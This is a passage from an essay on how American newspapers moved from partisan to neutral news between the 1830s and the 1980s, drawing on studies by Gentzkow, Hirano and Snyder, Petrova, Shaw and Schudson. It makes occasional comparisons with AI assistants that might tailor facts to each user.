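Rival papers also shared a good deal of their content. The American Antiquarian Society's *The News Media and the Making of America, 1730-1865* explains that the federal government let publishers exchange papers free of postage, so even a small weekly could clip news from nearly everywhere. The Viral Texts project uses software to find passages that recur across digitised newspapers. *Reprinting, Circulation, and the Network Author in Antebellum Newspapers* (Cordell, 2015) reports about 40,000 reprinted texts from before 1861. Most appeared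 only two or three times, but a significant minority ran in twenty or more papers. *Viral Images* (2026), a study of reprinted photographs, reports that the project has since identified over 100,000 clusters of reprinted text.

Little of the most reprinted material was politically contentious. A religious reflection on mortality appeared at least 50 times, and Queen Victoria's message to President Buchanan on the completion of the Atlantic telegraph cable at least 49 times. The second most reprinted text was a recipe for laundry starch. Lists, recipes, statistics and similar items made up 20 to 25 per cent of the top hundred. These counts probably miss some common political knowledge, since the software looks for repeated wording and would not match two reports of the same vote written in different words. But they are not evidence that Democrats and Whigs, the main opposing parties of the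 1840s, were reading the same account of a disputed event.

Editors of every party could also copy the proceedings of Congress from the *National Intelligencer*, which began as one party's project. Samuel Harrison Smith, whom Jefferson had invited to Washington, published the paper in the early 1800s and printed the proceedings on its second page. The reference publisher Gale describes the *Intelligencer* as virtually the only source of news about the national government for the first third of the century. Government subsidies helped to pay for it.

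Editors did not have to copy the public record, however, and it could become a shared fact only if those on both sides chose to pass it on. In 1837 John Quincy Adams, a former president then sitting in the House of Representatives, attacked the "gag rule" by which the House set aside petitions against slavery. He hoped the debate would be "read by the whole people". Brooke thinks Adams also feared that the party papers would refuse to print it.

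Nord makes the most favourable case for the party press. He grants that newspapers were "usually outrageously partisan" in the fifty years after independence and that they made every constitutional crisis worse. Yet he says that editors, by arguing with one another, spread a common political vocabulary of liberty, representation and popular sovereignty. This made a national conversation possible, even though people meant different things by the same words. Nord supports this with episodes and quotations rather than counts. His argument is also about nationhood, and readers who shared these ideals could still disagree about facts, such as whether a congressman had taken a bribe.

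### What newspapers called themselves

The simplest measure of a newspaper's partisanship is the label it gave itself. McGerr says that 95 per cent of daily and weekly papers claimed loyalty to a party in 1850, while Gentzkow and colleagues cite that year's census for a figure of about 85 per cent.

For later years, Gentzkow and colleagues used commercial directories, which listed each paper's politics. They covered the daily papers of the 152 cities that ranked among the hundred largest in any census from 1870 to 1920, excluding foreign-language, specialist and minor-party papers. Independents made up 11 per cent of these dailies in 1870 and 62 per cent in 1920, and their share of circulation rose from 26 to 73 per cent.

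Those 1920 figures include papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". Without those papers, independents made up 40 per cent of dailies and 44 per cent of circulation, down from 51 per cent of circulation in 1880. The steady rise therefore depends partly on which papers count as independent.

There are good reasons to distrust the label "independent". Until 1910 most of the growth in independent papers came from new papers, but in the 1910s net conversions of existing papers outnumbered new independent papers by 62 to 26. An editor could change a directory entry without changing the paper's articles. In 1928 a writer named Lawrence, whom Hirano and Snyder quote second-hand, complained that newspapers asked about their politics in a questionnaire "invariably reply 'independent'". By the 1930s more than half of papers called themselves independent in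 some form. A party label is better evidence, since an editor had little reason to claim a loyalty he did not have.

The sample of cities may also make the press look less partisan than it was for most readers. Hirano and Snyder found that weeklies and other non-daily papers were more partisan than dailies between 1880 and 1900, and the non-dailies carried more than 60 per cent of the country's newspaper circulation.

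### Two scandals, fifty years apart

Gentzkow and colleagues compared how 19 dailies, 17 of which existed at the time of each scandal, covered two scandals that embarrassed Republican administrations. They collected every article on each scandal from the weeks after it broke and from a later period of important disclosures. For each period, they listed the established facts and recorded how many each paper printed, how soon and at what length. To measure spin, they counted uses of "lie", its synonyms and the editorial "we" in the first two paragraphs of each article.

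The first scandal broke on 4 September 1872, during President Grant's campaign for re-election. The *New York Sun* published a letter, apparently by Congressman Oakes Ames, that listed politicians to whom he had sold shares in Crédit Mobilier, the construction arm of the Union Pacific Railroad. One year's dividends roughly equalled the price of a share. All but one of the politicians were Republican supporters of Grant. Four of the eight pro-Grant papers alluded to the letter that month but did not report it, and the other four took about two weeks to report it.

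| Papers, September 1872 | Listed facts printed | Space given to the story (pro-Grant papers = 1) | "Lie" or a synonym, per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Grant Republican (8) | 54% | 1 | 1.59 |
| Democratic or anti-Grant (5) | 69% | 3.9 | 0.29 |
| Independent (4) | 67% | 9.0 | 0.46 |

The first column of figures understates the difference. Eight of the nine facts were denials by the accused politicians, so a pro-Grant paper could score fairly well by printing the denials without ever properly reporting the charge. Weed's old paper, the *Albany Evening Journal*, called the story a libel "invented by knaves". The independents were not neutral either. One of them, the *Sun*, ran its scoop under the words "The King of Frauds".

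In February 1873 two congressional committees reported on the affair. This time the pro-Grant papers printed the listed facts as often as the others, although they gave the story only about a quarter as much space as the independents did. Every editor now had the same official findings, which may be why the accounts converged.

The second scandal began on 7 April 1922, when the *Wall Street News* reported that the government had leased a naval oil reserve at Teapot Dome in Wyoming to an oil company. By then the invective had disappeared, and Gentzkow and colleagues found too few uses of "lie" or the editorial "we" to score spin. But editors still left out facts. Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three Republican papers printed only one of the eight listed facts. All but one of the other papers printed more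 than half. The differences shrank again in January 1924, when an oil executive revealed that he had lent $100,000 to Albert Fall, the interior secretary who had approved the leases.

Newspapers changed their tone well before they stopped selecting facts. This was not entirely an improvement for people who read only one paper. A reader of the *Albany Evening Journal* in 1872 could tell from its furious tone that somebody had accused the vice-president of something, but a reader in April 1922 could not tell from it that the Teapot Dome leases existed. Gentzkow and colleagues argue that city readers were nevertheless better off in the 1920s, because most of them could get the story from an independent paper.

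The comparison has two weaknesses. Both scandals involved Republicans, so Gentzkow and colleagues could only guess that Democratic papers behaved the same way. The calmer language of 1922 may also be partly due to the subject, because that story started as a dull report on oil leases, while the earlier one was an accusation of bribery in the middle of a presidential campaign.

A separate count of words over a hundred years makes it unlikely that this was the whole explanation. In the 1850s "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January", and by the 1920s only a thirtieth as often. Use of "honest", a word papers often used to defend allies, fell by about half from the late nineteenth century to the 1920s. Books also used "honest" less over time, but most of that decline came about half a century earlier, so newspapers were not simply following a general change in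 style. The archive held only ten to fifty papers for any one year, mostly from small towns.

### A century of party coverage

Hirano and Snyder avoid both self-descriptions and hand-picked stories. They reason that a Republican paper will give more room to Republican affairs than a Democratic paper will, even if both report accurately. Using the archive Newspapers.com, they counted the pages on which each paper mentioned, for example, a "Republican convention" or "Republican committee", and did the same for the Democratic equivalents. If R and D are the two counts, a paper's Republican share of coverage is

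R / (R + D)

Hirano and Snyder scored each newspaper by its share of Republican pages, so a paper with 60 Republican pages and 40 Democratic ones scores 0.6. They calculated this share for six subjects and took the average. Four are routine party business: committees, conventions, primaries and rallies. The fifth is election forecasts and results, with phrases such as "Republican victory". The sixth is hostile talk of party "bosses" and "machines", which counts in favour of the other party.

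To identify each paper's party from 1880 to 1920, they looked for candidates' names under the paper's title and used the directory label where they found none. In 3,057 cases they had both for the same paper and year, and the two disagreed in only ten. The directory's party labels are therefore reliable for this period, even if its "independent" label is not.

Hirano and Snyder then subtracted the average score of Democratic papers from that of Republican papers in the same state. Any sensible editor will write more about Republicans where they usually win, so comparing papers across states would have counted some ordinary news judgement as partisanship.

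The early sample contains 1,985 papers. Between 1880 and 1900, Republican papers had an average coverage score of 0.66 and Democratic papers 0.35. The gap was 0.26 within states, and the same between rival papers in a single city. It was widest for talk of bosses and machines, at 0.50, and narrowest for committees, at 0.14. Independent and minor-party papers fell in between, averaging 0.54. The scores thus matched the editors' open endorsements, which is the main reason to trust the scores in later decades, when fewer papers declared a party.

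To measure the long-term trend, Hirano and Snyder used 414 papers whose coverage they could follow for at least fifty years. The within-state gap in coverage averaged 0.26 in the late 1880s, 0.15 in 1914–1920 and zero in 1974–1980. At least as much of the decline came after 1920 as before it. The gap was still more than half its earlier size in the years when three-fifths of big-city dailies came to call themselves independent. Papers kept their original classification even if they later dropped the party label, so a change of label could not produce the decline. The gap never dropped suddenly, so it is hard to attribute the decline to a single event, such as the election of 1896 or the arrival of radio.

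Partisan differences in language faded sooner than differences in the amount of coverage. In the 1890s, Republican papers wrote of an "election bill" to protect voting rights, while Democratic papers called it the "force bill", and the gap in their choice of terms was 0.31. The gap was 0.20 for President Roosevelt's 1937 plan for the Supreme Court, which opponents called "court packing", and 0.01 by 1949 for the choice between "national health insurance" and "socialized medicine". By the 1930s, the papers no longer divided along party lines over accusations of corruption and waste. Hirano and Snyder regard this pattern as provisional because it rests on a short list of phrases, but it agrees with the evidence from the two scandals.

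They also extended the series to 2018 and found no significant rise in partisanship after 1980, although voting in Congress became much more polarised in those years. For this period they relied mainly on how widely papers in the same state differed from one another, which can be measured without knowing a paper's party. Their sample shrank to about 200 papers in the 2010s, and about 100 for some calculations. The result applies only to newspapers, not to the talk radio and cable channels that grew over the same period.

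A search for party conventions and committees can miss partisanship in other coverage. An editor could give both parties' meetings equal space and still report every tax dispute from one side, and the main index would not detect it. The long sample also provides almost no evidence about differences between parties in the South, where Tennessee was the only state with a long-lived Republican daily. Elsewhere in the region, few readers could have compared rival dailies for long.

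### Restored or built

If Americans shared a factual baseline before the party press broke it up, the decline of partisanship restored it. Otherwise, editors and others built one for the first time. The difference matters for AI assistants because people might expect a restored baseline to recover by itself from a new disruption, while one that took a century to build may depend on continued support.

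The press of the Revolution and the 1780s is the best candidate for an earlier age of common facts, and many press historians describe it as seeking consensus. Brooke's account suggests that much of this consensus came from excluding people. Patriot printers closed their pages to Loyalists, who opposed independence. During the debate over the Constitution, printers published its opponents but overwhelmingly favoured its supporters, and a New York crowd wrecked the office of an editor who kept opposing it. In 1794, when farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a tax on whiskey, Federalist editors everywhere condemned them as traitors. Nord thinks this was the "last gasp" of a central voice in American newspapers, if they ever had one.

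Few people read newspapers in those years. Brooke estimates that printers produced 1.2 copies a year for each free inhabitant in 1790, compared with 19.4 in 1850. Such a small circulation could not have given most of the country a shared baseline. It is therefore much more accurate to say that newspapers built a shared baseline than that they restored one. Editors of the partisan era had already made some of its parts, such as the free exchange of papers and the printed record of Congress, and wire agencies later added others.

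This conclusion covers only what editors printed. Researchers cannot survey the readers of 1850, and the indirect evidence about them is mixed. The historians Glenn Altschuler and Stuart Blumin, whose work Brooke discusses, argue that many voters found party struggles boring and distrusted politicians. Brooke found that in the elections of 1840 and 1844 turnout was lower where newspapers were plentiful, and he concludes that the spoken word still mattered a great deal. Some people may therefore have absorbed much less partisanship than their newspapers contained, and others may have got plenty of it from speeches.

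The party press gave each side a shared set of facts. Between 1880 and 1910, a paper's coverage correlated with how its county voted (0.53), so many neighbours probably read news with the same slant. People who took the same party paper saw the same facts and could reasonably assume that fellow party members had seen them too. They could arrive at a rally already agreeing on their grievances. Assistants that tailored the facts to each user would not provide this common ground, even within a party.

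## Why newspapers became less partisan: three explanations tested

American newspapers became less partisan so gradually that almost any slow change in American life between 1880 and 1980 might explain it. Historians have concentrated on commercial, political and professional explanations. The commercial explanation is that publishers came to earn more from a large mixed readership than from a party. The political explanation is that the parties lost the resources and loyal voters that had sustained their newspapers. The professional explanation is that journalists adopted the objectivity norm and held one another to it. Economists have tested the commercial explanation fairly thoroughly, the political one in part and the professional one hardly at all.

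### Cheaper paper and larger audiences

Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin treat partisanship as a decision to suppress stories. In their model, an editor with a story that would hurt the paper's own side weighs the political cost of printing it against the readers it would bring in. The editor prints the story if

C(a − c) + rω > 0

Here C is the number of people who buy the paper only when it carries real news, a is the advertising income from each reader, and c is the cost of printing one more copy. The term ω is the story's political value to the paper's side, which is negative for a damaging story, and r is how much the editor, or a politician who pays the editor, cares about that value.

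Suppose printing a damaging story would cost an editor $40 in party favours. If the story brings in 1,000 extra readers, each worth one cent after printing costs, the paper earns $10 and the editor suppresses it. If it brings in 5,000 readers worth two cents each, the paper earns $100 and the editor prints it. This assumes that the party's payment does not grow as fast as the readership, but a party might well pay more for the loyalty of a paper that more people read.

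Printing costs fell. Papermakers began to use wood pulp instead of rags in 1867, and by 1910 the real price of newsprint was a fifth of its 1870 level. When the *New York Times* started in 1851, the newsprint in each issue cost about a cent, the same as the price of the paper. Presses also improved, and by the 1890s one press could print at least 24,000 twelve-page papers an hour. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin estimate that the cost of machinery per page in 1890 was a fifteenth of its 1870 level. Daily circulation rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920. Advertising supplied half of newspapers' income in 1880 and 64 per cent in 1910, and the historian Gerald Baldasty concludes that advertisers replaced the parties as the "chief financial angel" of the press.

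The best evidence that scale mattered comes from comparing cities. James Hamilton found that independent papers had a larger share of circulation in more populous cities, and Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin extended the analysis to 148 cities from 1870 to 1920. They found that when a city's population doubled, the independents' share tended to rise by about seven percentage points. At that rate, population growth accounts for about 15 of the 47 points the share gained over those fifty years. They presume that cheaper production and growing advertising account for much of the rest, but acknowledge that they cannot tell which mattered more because all these things changed together.

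### Advertising rates and Massachusetts by-laws

Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, isolated the effect of advertising more carefully. She used the yearly directories of an advertising agency, N. W. Ayer, which listed each newspaper's politics, circulation and price for ten lines of advertising. Her data cover 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885. She divided the advertising rate by circulation to estimate what each reader was worth to a publisher, then tested whether papers were more likely to be independent when that figure rose in their area.

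When local advertising rates rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates typically varied, a newspaper became 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent, depending on the method. New papers, which had no party ties to break, were also more likely to start as independents where advertising rates were high. Petrova calculates that rising rates explain 32 per cent of the growth of independent papers in her sample, but that growth was less than two percentage points because she had only a few years of data.

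These results could also have arisen because independent papers were able to charge advertisers more, or because readers' politics changed in the places where business was growing. Petrova therefore turned to local by-laws in Massachusetts. In 1873 a patent medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls caused a scandal that led to many restrictions on outdoor advertising. Businesses that could no longer put up signs had more reason to advertise in newspapers, which could then charge more. Other by-laws restricted the distribution of handbills and newspapers in the street, which made newspaper advertising less profitable. Neither kind of rule had an obvious connection with the politics of the local press, so Petrova could use them to isolate differences in advertising rates that independent papers had not caused.

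Using these rules, she found that a one-standard-deviation rise in rates made a paper 6.0 to 9.6 points more likely to be independent when she left out Boston, and 44 to 73 points more likely when she included it. Most of that difference arises because rates varied about seven times as much with Boston in the sample, so a one-standard-deviation rise was that much larger. The direction agrees with the national results, but the sample without Boston contains only 128 observations, and one of the estimates from it is not statistically significant. A rule against handing out newspapers could also have affected independents directly if, for example, they relied more than party papers on street sales.

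Petrova's circulation figures cast doubt on a basic assumption of the commercial account, that papers became independent to win readers from both parties. Independent dailies did have larger circulations than party dailies, but about 90 per cent of the papers in her sample were weeklies, and independent weeklies had smaller circulations than partisan ones. Petrova suggests that the independent weeklies served readers whom the party papers had neglected, or that their editors valued the freedom to print their own opinions and could now afford it. Editors who wanted that freedom had no particular reason to be neutral.

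In her data, 280 papers gave up a party affiliation to become independent, but 259 independent papers took one up. The papers that switched mostly had low circulations, and many had started as independents and joined a party within a year or two. Parties were still a good source of money for struggling editors in the 1880s.

### Parties with less to offer

State governments gave editors much of that money. In the 1850s, state printing contracts supplied about half the revenue of the large party papers in Wisconsin's capital, according to a study cited in *Do Newspapers Serve the State?* (Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues, 2014). In 1868 Ohio's Democratic legislature appointed a Democratic newspaper editor as clerk to the state senate and paid him for 462 days' work in a single year. A party could also punish disloyalty. When the *Detroit Free Press* refused to support Horace Greeley, the Democratic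 candidate for president in 1872, its editor had to raise capital to buy out a fellow owner who disagreed.

Richard Kaplan, who studied the Detroit press, argues that independent newspapers could not flourish until both parties had lost legitimacy and control of resources. He dates the break to 1896, when the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan on a platform that frightened many wealthy supporters. In a passage quoted by the Washington Monthly, Kaplan describes Democratic papers deserting the party "en masse" and the *New York Times* and *Detroit Free Press* issuing "declarations of independence".

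A newspaper could be independent of a party and still take political sides. When Adolph Ochs took over the *Times* in 1896, he promised to give the news "without fear or favor". Schudson (2001) points out in *The objectivity norm in American journalism* that historians rarely quote the next paragraph, in which Ochs committed the paper to sound money, low taxes and limited government. Ochs and his top editors also marched in a parade for the "Gold Democrats", who, like Ochs, had broken with Bryan, their party's candidate.

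McGerr gives more weight to voters. In the late nineteenth century, reformers attacked party loyalty and called for campaigns with more pamphlets and fewer parades. By 1896 most of the country had adopted the Australian ballot, a state-printed list of all the candidates that people marked in private. Voters had previously handed in a ticket printed by their party, often in full view. Schudson argues that such reforms taught people to see voting as a choice among candidates rather than a show of allegiance. If readers no longer thought of themselves as party members first, editors had less reason to address them that way.

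Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues tested whether government patronage shaped the press, using data on nearly all general daily newspapers from 1869 to 1928. If it did, a party's newspapers should have gained a larger share of circulation when that party took over a state. The researchers tracked the Democratic share of partisan circulation as control of governorships and legislatures changed, allowing for how each state voted for president. They also looked separately at close elections for governor, where the winner was decided almost by chance, so the winning party's newspapers should have had no advantage except that their party held office.

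Neither method detected any effect of control of the state on which papers opened or closed, what they cost, how many pages they had or how often they mentioned each party's candidate. This was also true in state capitals, and in places where readers were poor and advertising was cheap. The exception was the South after the Civil War, where the Democratic share of daily circulation rose by about ten points when Democrats took back governments that had subsidised Republican papers.

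This result is stronger evidence against an immediate effect of patronage than against a gradual one. If a new government changed the press at once, the data rule out a shift of more than 2.2 percentage points. If its influence built up year by year, they rule out only a gain of more than 1.7 points a year, which could still add up to 17 points over a decade. Both central estimates are close to zero, so large effects seem unlikely.

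The test also concerns the balance between Democratic and Republican papers, not how many papers had a party at all. Editors on both sides might have stayed loyal because they expected their party to have its turn in office. Petrova found signs of something like this. Papers in county seats, where officials had printing contracts to give out, were less likely to be independent, although these towns were richer and had higher advertising rates. Papers were also less likely to be independent in the presidential election years of 1880 and 1884, even though the economy grew fastest in 1880 and 1881. But county seats also had many lawyers, officials and candidates, who would have wanted party news even if nobody had subsidised it. Patronage probably helped individual editors more than it shaped what their readers could buy.

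### A rule for reporters

Schudson objects that the commercial and technological accounts might explain why reporters wrote in a certain way, but not why they came to believe that writing otherwise was wrong. He observes that most people like ice cream, but nobody blames those who do not. If fairness was already profitable, publishers had no need to turn it into a moral duty.

He identifies four conditions under which a group puts its habits into words as moral rules, and finds all four in American journalism by the 1920s. He takes the first two from ideas associated with the sociologist Émile Durkheim and the other two from Max Weber.

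- **Ceremony.** Groups state their ideals when they gather to celebrate themselves or welcome new members. Newspaper editors formed their first national professional association in 1922–23 and adopted a code of ethics at its opening convention.
- **Contact with outsiders.** A group defines itself against its neighbours. By 1920 one critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington, and reporters wanted to distinguish themselves from the press agents who supplied them with stories.
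- **Training.** A group that must teach many newcomers at once needs rules it can state simply. Journalism schools and their textbooks did this.
- **Control.** Managers want rules for subordinates whom they cannot watch all day. Editors of large newsrooms could use objectivity to keep junior reporters in check, and in the 1930s publishers used it as an argument against a reporters' union.

These conditions explain why journalists had a norm, but not why they chose this one. Schudson attributes the choice to the prestige of science at the time and to the reformers' dislike of parties. He supports this by comparing the United States with Europe, where journalists adopted the norm later and with less fervour. He notes that European journalists faced fewer press agents, had no comparable movement against parties and often saw themselves as literary figures. Cheap newsprint and fast presses were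 not unique to the United States, so the comparison counts against a purely technological explanation.

He also doubts that neutrality was the best way to make money. Readership was growing so fast that many styles of journalism were profitable, and two of the most successful publishers, William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer, ran loudly partisan papers. He is equally sceptical that the telegraph explains the change, because the share of campaign stories in Wisconsin newspapers that came by wire rose from zero to 47 per cent between 1852 and 1880, but measured bias did not fall.

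The evidence for Schudson's account is weaker than the evidence for Petrova's. He relies on speeches, textbooks and codes, and did not measure whether papers that embraced the norm became less partisan than papers that ignored it. The timing is also a problem, because he dates the full norm to the 1920s, when the decline in partisan coverage was well under way. He recognises this, and writes that by then the norm "was already operating in the daily activities of American journalists". On that view, the code recorded a change that newsrooms had already made and gave it moral force.

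### The causes side by side

Unusually, Hirano and Snyder tested several explanations on the same newspapers over a whole century. They estimated the long-run trend in each paper's Republican share of coverage, first on its own and then with a possible cause held constant. If growing county populations had pushed papers towards the middle, for example, holding population constant should remove most of the trend.

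| Possible cause | What Hirano and Snyder measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger advertising market | County population, 1880–1980 | Trend almost unchanged |
| Larger advertising market | County wealth, 1880–1912 | Trend almost unchanged |
| Readers evenly split between parties | Republican share of the vote | Trend almost unchanged |
| Weaker party loyalty | How much the Republican vote varied between offices and years | Trend almost identical |
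| Competition from radio | Growth in household ownership, 1930–1940 | No significant relationship |
| Competition from television | Growth in household ownership, 1950–1960 | No significant relationship |

Some of these factors help explain why papers differed from one another. For example, papers in more populous counties were less partisan. But these factors explain change over time much less well. Counties served by Republican papers and those served by Democratic papers grew further apart in their voting from the 1880s to the 1910s, while the papers were becoming more alike. In the typical county, the share of households with a radio rose from a quarter to three-quarters during the 1930s, but papers in counties where radio spread fastest changed no more than the others.

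Hirano and Snyder then put population, vote share, vote variability and total party coverage into one calculation. Together these accounted for a noticeable share of the convergence, but most of it remained unexplained. Even that share may overstate the effect of causes outside journalism. A paper that began to follow the objectivity norm might have kept its coverage of its own party and added more about the other, which would raise total coverage. The calculation would then attribute some of the convergence caused by the norm to total coverage.

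In other respects the regressions probably understate the causes' effects. County population is only a rough measure of what advertisers would pay, and many papers served a single town. When researchers measure a cause badly, its estimated effect usually shrinks. The regressions are also poor at detecting causes that affected the whole country at once. If national advertising or a new idea of good reporting had spread everywhere at the same pace, its effect would have been counted as part of the general trend. Hirano and Snyder had no measure of professional norms, and they could not count wire stories reliably because many papers printed them without credit.

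The gap between the two parties' papers never dropped sharply, so a single event, such as the election of 1896 or the arrival of the Linotype typesetting machine, could be the main cause only if its effects took decades to spread. That is unlikely for any event of the 1890s, because the gap was still narrowing in the 1970s. A small drop just after 1900 gives Kaplan some support, but it is minor compared with the change over the whole century.

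### What a norm can explain

The timing counts against the claim that the objectivity norm produced neutral news. About two-fifths of the decline in partisan coverage had already happened by the late 1910s, before editors adopted their code, and harsh language had begun to fade even earlier. The norm could have contributed to the rest of the decline, but no one has shown by how much. Hirano and Snyder suggest that professional standards may have discouraged openly insulting language before they affected how much space each party received.

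The case of George Booth, a Detroit publisher, shows how hard it is to separate principle from commercial interest. In the early 1900s he began to describe his newspaper's duty as "public service" and "impartiality". He also turned down a governor's offer to appoint his brother to the United States Senate, explaining that it did his paper no harm if local businesses thought of its rival as a "machine paper supported by public pap".

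Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the norm of independence developed where independence was already profitable and parties were losing influence, and that it then gave journalists a reason to stay impartial when they were tempted to take sides on a particular story. An AI company can quickly write a neutrality rule for its assistant. But if users like agreement, and the company can tailor answers to each of them instead of having to please a mixed audience, the rule would have to work against the company's commercial interest, and the history of American newspapers offers little evidence that a norm can do that alone.

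## The practices and institutions that gave readers common facts

Readers share facts only when the same reports reach them. Two newspapers can both follow the objectivity norm and still leave their readers with different facts if one fills its front page with a strike and the other with a trade treaty. American wire agencies began to make a common supply of news possible in the 1840s, and three television networks later provided it more completely. Editors' codes and federal broadcasting rules supported it, though there is less evidence that they made much difference.

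### One report for papers of every party

A wire agency supplies the same reports to many news outlets. The largest American one, the Associated Press (AP), grew out of the Mexican–American War of 1846–48, when Moses Beach of the New York *Sun* paid riders to carry dispatches across Alabama faster than the mail. According to New America's *A Different Kind of AP History*, Beach offered rival New York dailies an equal share in the venture, and four accepted.

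AP soon served papers that backed different parties, so its reporters could not openly favour any of them. Lawrence Gobright, its Washington agent, told a House committee in February 1862 that he sent facts to papers of every political leaning and left the comments to their editors. The history site What It Means to Be American connects this testimony with AP's standards of objectivity. Many scholars trace the neutral style of American news to this commercial need, as the media scholar Matthew Jordan notes in Nieman Lab's *The AP's handling of Emily Wilder is just the latest example* (2021). In the terms of Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, AP had a mixed audience, and any slant that pleased one side would have offended the other.

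The news agencies left no complete archive, so Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Newswire*, rebuilt an archive from scans of front pages printed between 1878 and 1977. They trained a model to recognise copies of the same report even when editors had shortened it. They found 2.7 million different wire reports, each printed about twelve times on average. Together, these roughly 32 million printings made up nearly a quarter of the front-page articles in the collection. About 37 per cent of the reports concerned politics, and those that mentioned President Eisenhower ran in about 34 papers on average. By contrast, the most reprinted texts before the Civil War included a recipe for laundry starch.

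These counts show how far a report travelled, but Silcock and colleagues did not sort the papers by party. Rival papers in the same city also often used different agencies. According to the magazine America, established papers kept AP membership to themselves, so their local competitors had to buy from United Press or William Randolph Hearst's International News Service.

Editors could also change the wire copy they bought, and they wrote their own headlines. McRae (2025), in *Southern Newswires*, collected 57.5 million articles from Southern newspapers of 1960–75 and identified about one in six as wire copy. He notes that editors often cut or reworded a dispatch but left the agency's name on it. Two readers could therefore each believe they had read AP's account of a civil rights march when their editors had cut different paragraphs. McRae kept every local version so that researchers can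 measure such changes, but he has not yet measured them.

A common source can also spread the same error to many papers. On 7 November 1918, four days before the armistice, papers across the country printed extra editions announcing the end of the First World War, based on a United Press dispatch. Church bells rang and the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading. Omissions were harder to notice, because readers of AP's 894 member papers could not find what AP left out by buying another member's paper. In 1913 Max Eastman, editor of the socialist magazine *The Masses*, called AP a "Truth Trust" and accused it of suppressing labour's side of the mining strikes in West Virginia and Colorado. AP used its political influence to have him charged with criminal libel.

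### What Shaw counted in Wisconsin

*News Bias and the Telegraph* (Shaw, 1967) is the best-known attempt to measure how wire copy affected partisan news. Shaw read 441 issues of Wisconsin dailies published in October of presidential election years between 1852 and 1916, and found 1,097 stories about the candidates. He counted a story as biased if its words of praise or blame left a reader with a good or bad feeling about a candidate.

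The share of the campaign stories that came by wire rose from 47 per cent in 1880 to 89 per cent in 1884, while the proportion of biased stories fell from 42 to 3 per cent. Shaw attributes the jump in wire copy partly to Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, which had bought two competitors and begun to send four messages at once along a single wire. Telegraph news fell from more than 5 per cent of the *Boston Evening Transcript*'s costs in 1879 to less than 3 per cent in 1883.

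| Election years | Wire stories judged biased | Other stories judged biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1852–1880 | 23.2% of 56 | 53.0% of 264 |
| 1884–1916 | 1.4% of 653 | 34.7% of 124 |

Across wire and local stories together, the share of biased stories fell from 48 to 7 per cent. If each kind had kept its earlier rate of bias and only the mixture had changed, the figure would have fallen to about 28 per cent. By this rough calculation, about half the decline came from wire copy replacing local stories, and the rest came from both kinds becoming less biased. Editors had once inserted their own comments into wire dispatches, but after 1880 they almost always ran them unaltered. Shaw suggests that local reporters may have learned to imitate the wire style, though he did not test this.

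His results started a long dispute. The media theorist James Carey made the boldest claim for the telegraph, that it removed regional speech from the news and turned correspondents who analysed events into suppliers of bare facts. Schudson, whose explanation of the objectivity norm gives more weight to professional identity, objects that wire copy spread for decades before 1880 without reducing bias. Bias rose again between 1888 and 1892. Schudson also thinks 1884 was an unusual year, because many prominent Republican papers deserted their party's candidate, James G. Blaine, and most partisan papers in Wisconsin were Republican.

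Shaw's figures partly answer this objection. He found below-average bias in coverage of all nine elections from 1884 to 1916, which a single unusual campaign could not explain. Before 1880, wire copy could hardly have made the news less biased while editors were still adding abuse to it. But Schudson is right that the telegraph did not determine the style of news writing. Maras, in *Why and when did journalistic objectivity arise?*, cites evidence that agencies sent biased and even false dispatches, as well as an 1894 handbook that explained how to pad a bare announcement with invented details.

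The larger weakness is that Shaw measured only praise and blame. An editor could print AP's neutral reports of his own party's rallies, ignore the other party's, and score as unbiased. Hirano and Snyder found that papers kept giving their own party more coverage for decades, which suggests that many did something like this. The Wisconsin evidence therefore supports the conclusion that wire copy gave papers of different parties much of the same wording, but it doesn't show how often they chose the same stories.

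### Rules inside the newsroom

Editors developed their own ways to keep a paper's politics out of its reports. The most visible was to put opinion on a separate page, so that a paper could campaign for a candidate and still print the same news as its rivals. This was important by the middle of the twentieth century, because most owners favoured the same party. Schudson (2022), in *What Does "Trust in the Media" Mean?*, agrees with Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate in 1952, that newspapers' editorial pages overwhelmingly backed Republicans. Partisan differences in news coverage were still close to disappearing.

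Newspapers did not always separate news from editorial opinion. Norris compared the length, headlines and content of campaign stories in five Michigan papers that all endorsed Robert Griffin, the Republican candidate for the Senate in 1966. The *Detroit Free Press*, *Grand Rapids Press* and *Flint Journal* kept their preference out of the news, while the *Detroit News* and *Lansing State Journal* did not. The study covers a single race, but it directly tests whether papers kept opinion out of their reporting.

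Attribution, the practice of naming who made a claim, let editors of different parties print the same statement and disagree about it elsewhere. It developed with the interview. Before the Civil War, reporters talked to officials without quoting them. Andrew Johnson became the first president to give an interview in 1868, and by the 1880s interviews were routine. Readers could now tell a senator's claim from the reporter's, although attribution did not show whether the claim was true.

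In 1913 the *New York World* opened a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play to investigate complaints and correct errors. Its director, Isaac White, noticed that the paper's shipwreck stories always mentioned the rescue of a ship's cat. A reporter explained that one real cat had made a good story, and that editors had scolded reporters at competing papers for missing it, so all the reporters began putting a cat in every shipwreck story. The papers agreed because they were copying one another, so agreement between sources did not prove accuracy.

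The American Society of Newspaper Editors wrote such habits into its Canons of Journalism in 1923. Under the canon on impartiality, news reports "should be free from opinion or bias of any kind". Compliance was voluntary, and no one has shown that papers whose editors signed up to the Canons changed their coverage more than other papers did.

In 1920 Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz reviewed three years of the *New York Times*'s reports on the Russian Revolution and counted 91 statements that the Bolsheviks had fallen or were about to fall. Lippmann concluded that good intentions were not enough and that journalists needed training in how to test evidence. He wrote that the only unity possible in a divided society was "unity of method, rather than of aim". People who shared a procedure for checking claims could settle a factual dispute even if they wanted opposite things.

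Many reporters relied on prepared statements. Schudson reports that journalists of the 1920s passed around estimates that press agents had inspired 50 or 60 per cent of the stories even in the *Times*. No one seems to have verified them. If they were roughly right, much of what readers knew in common was what publicists had wanted them to know.

### Conditions on a broadcasting licence

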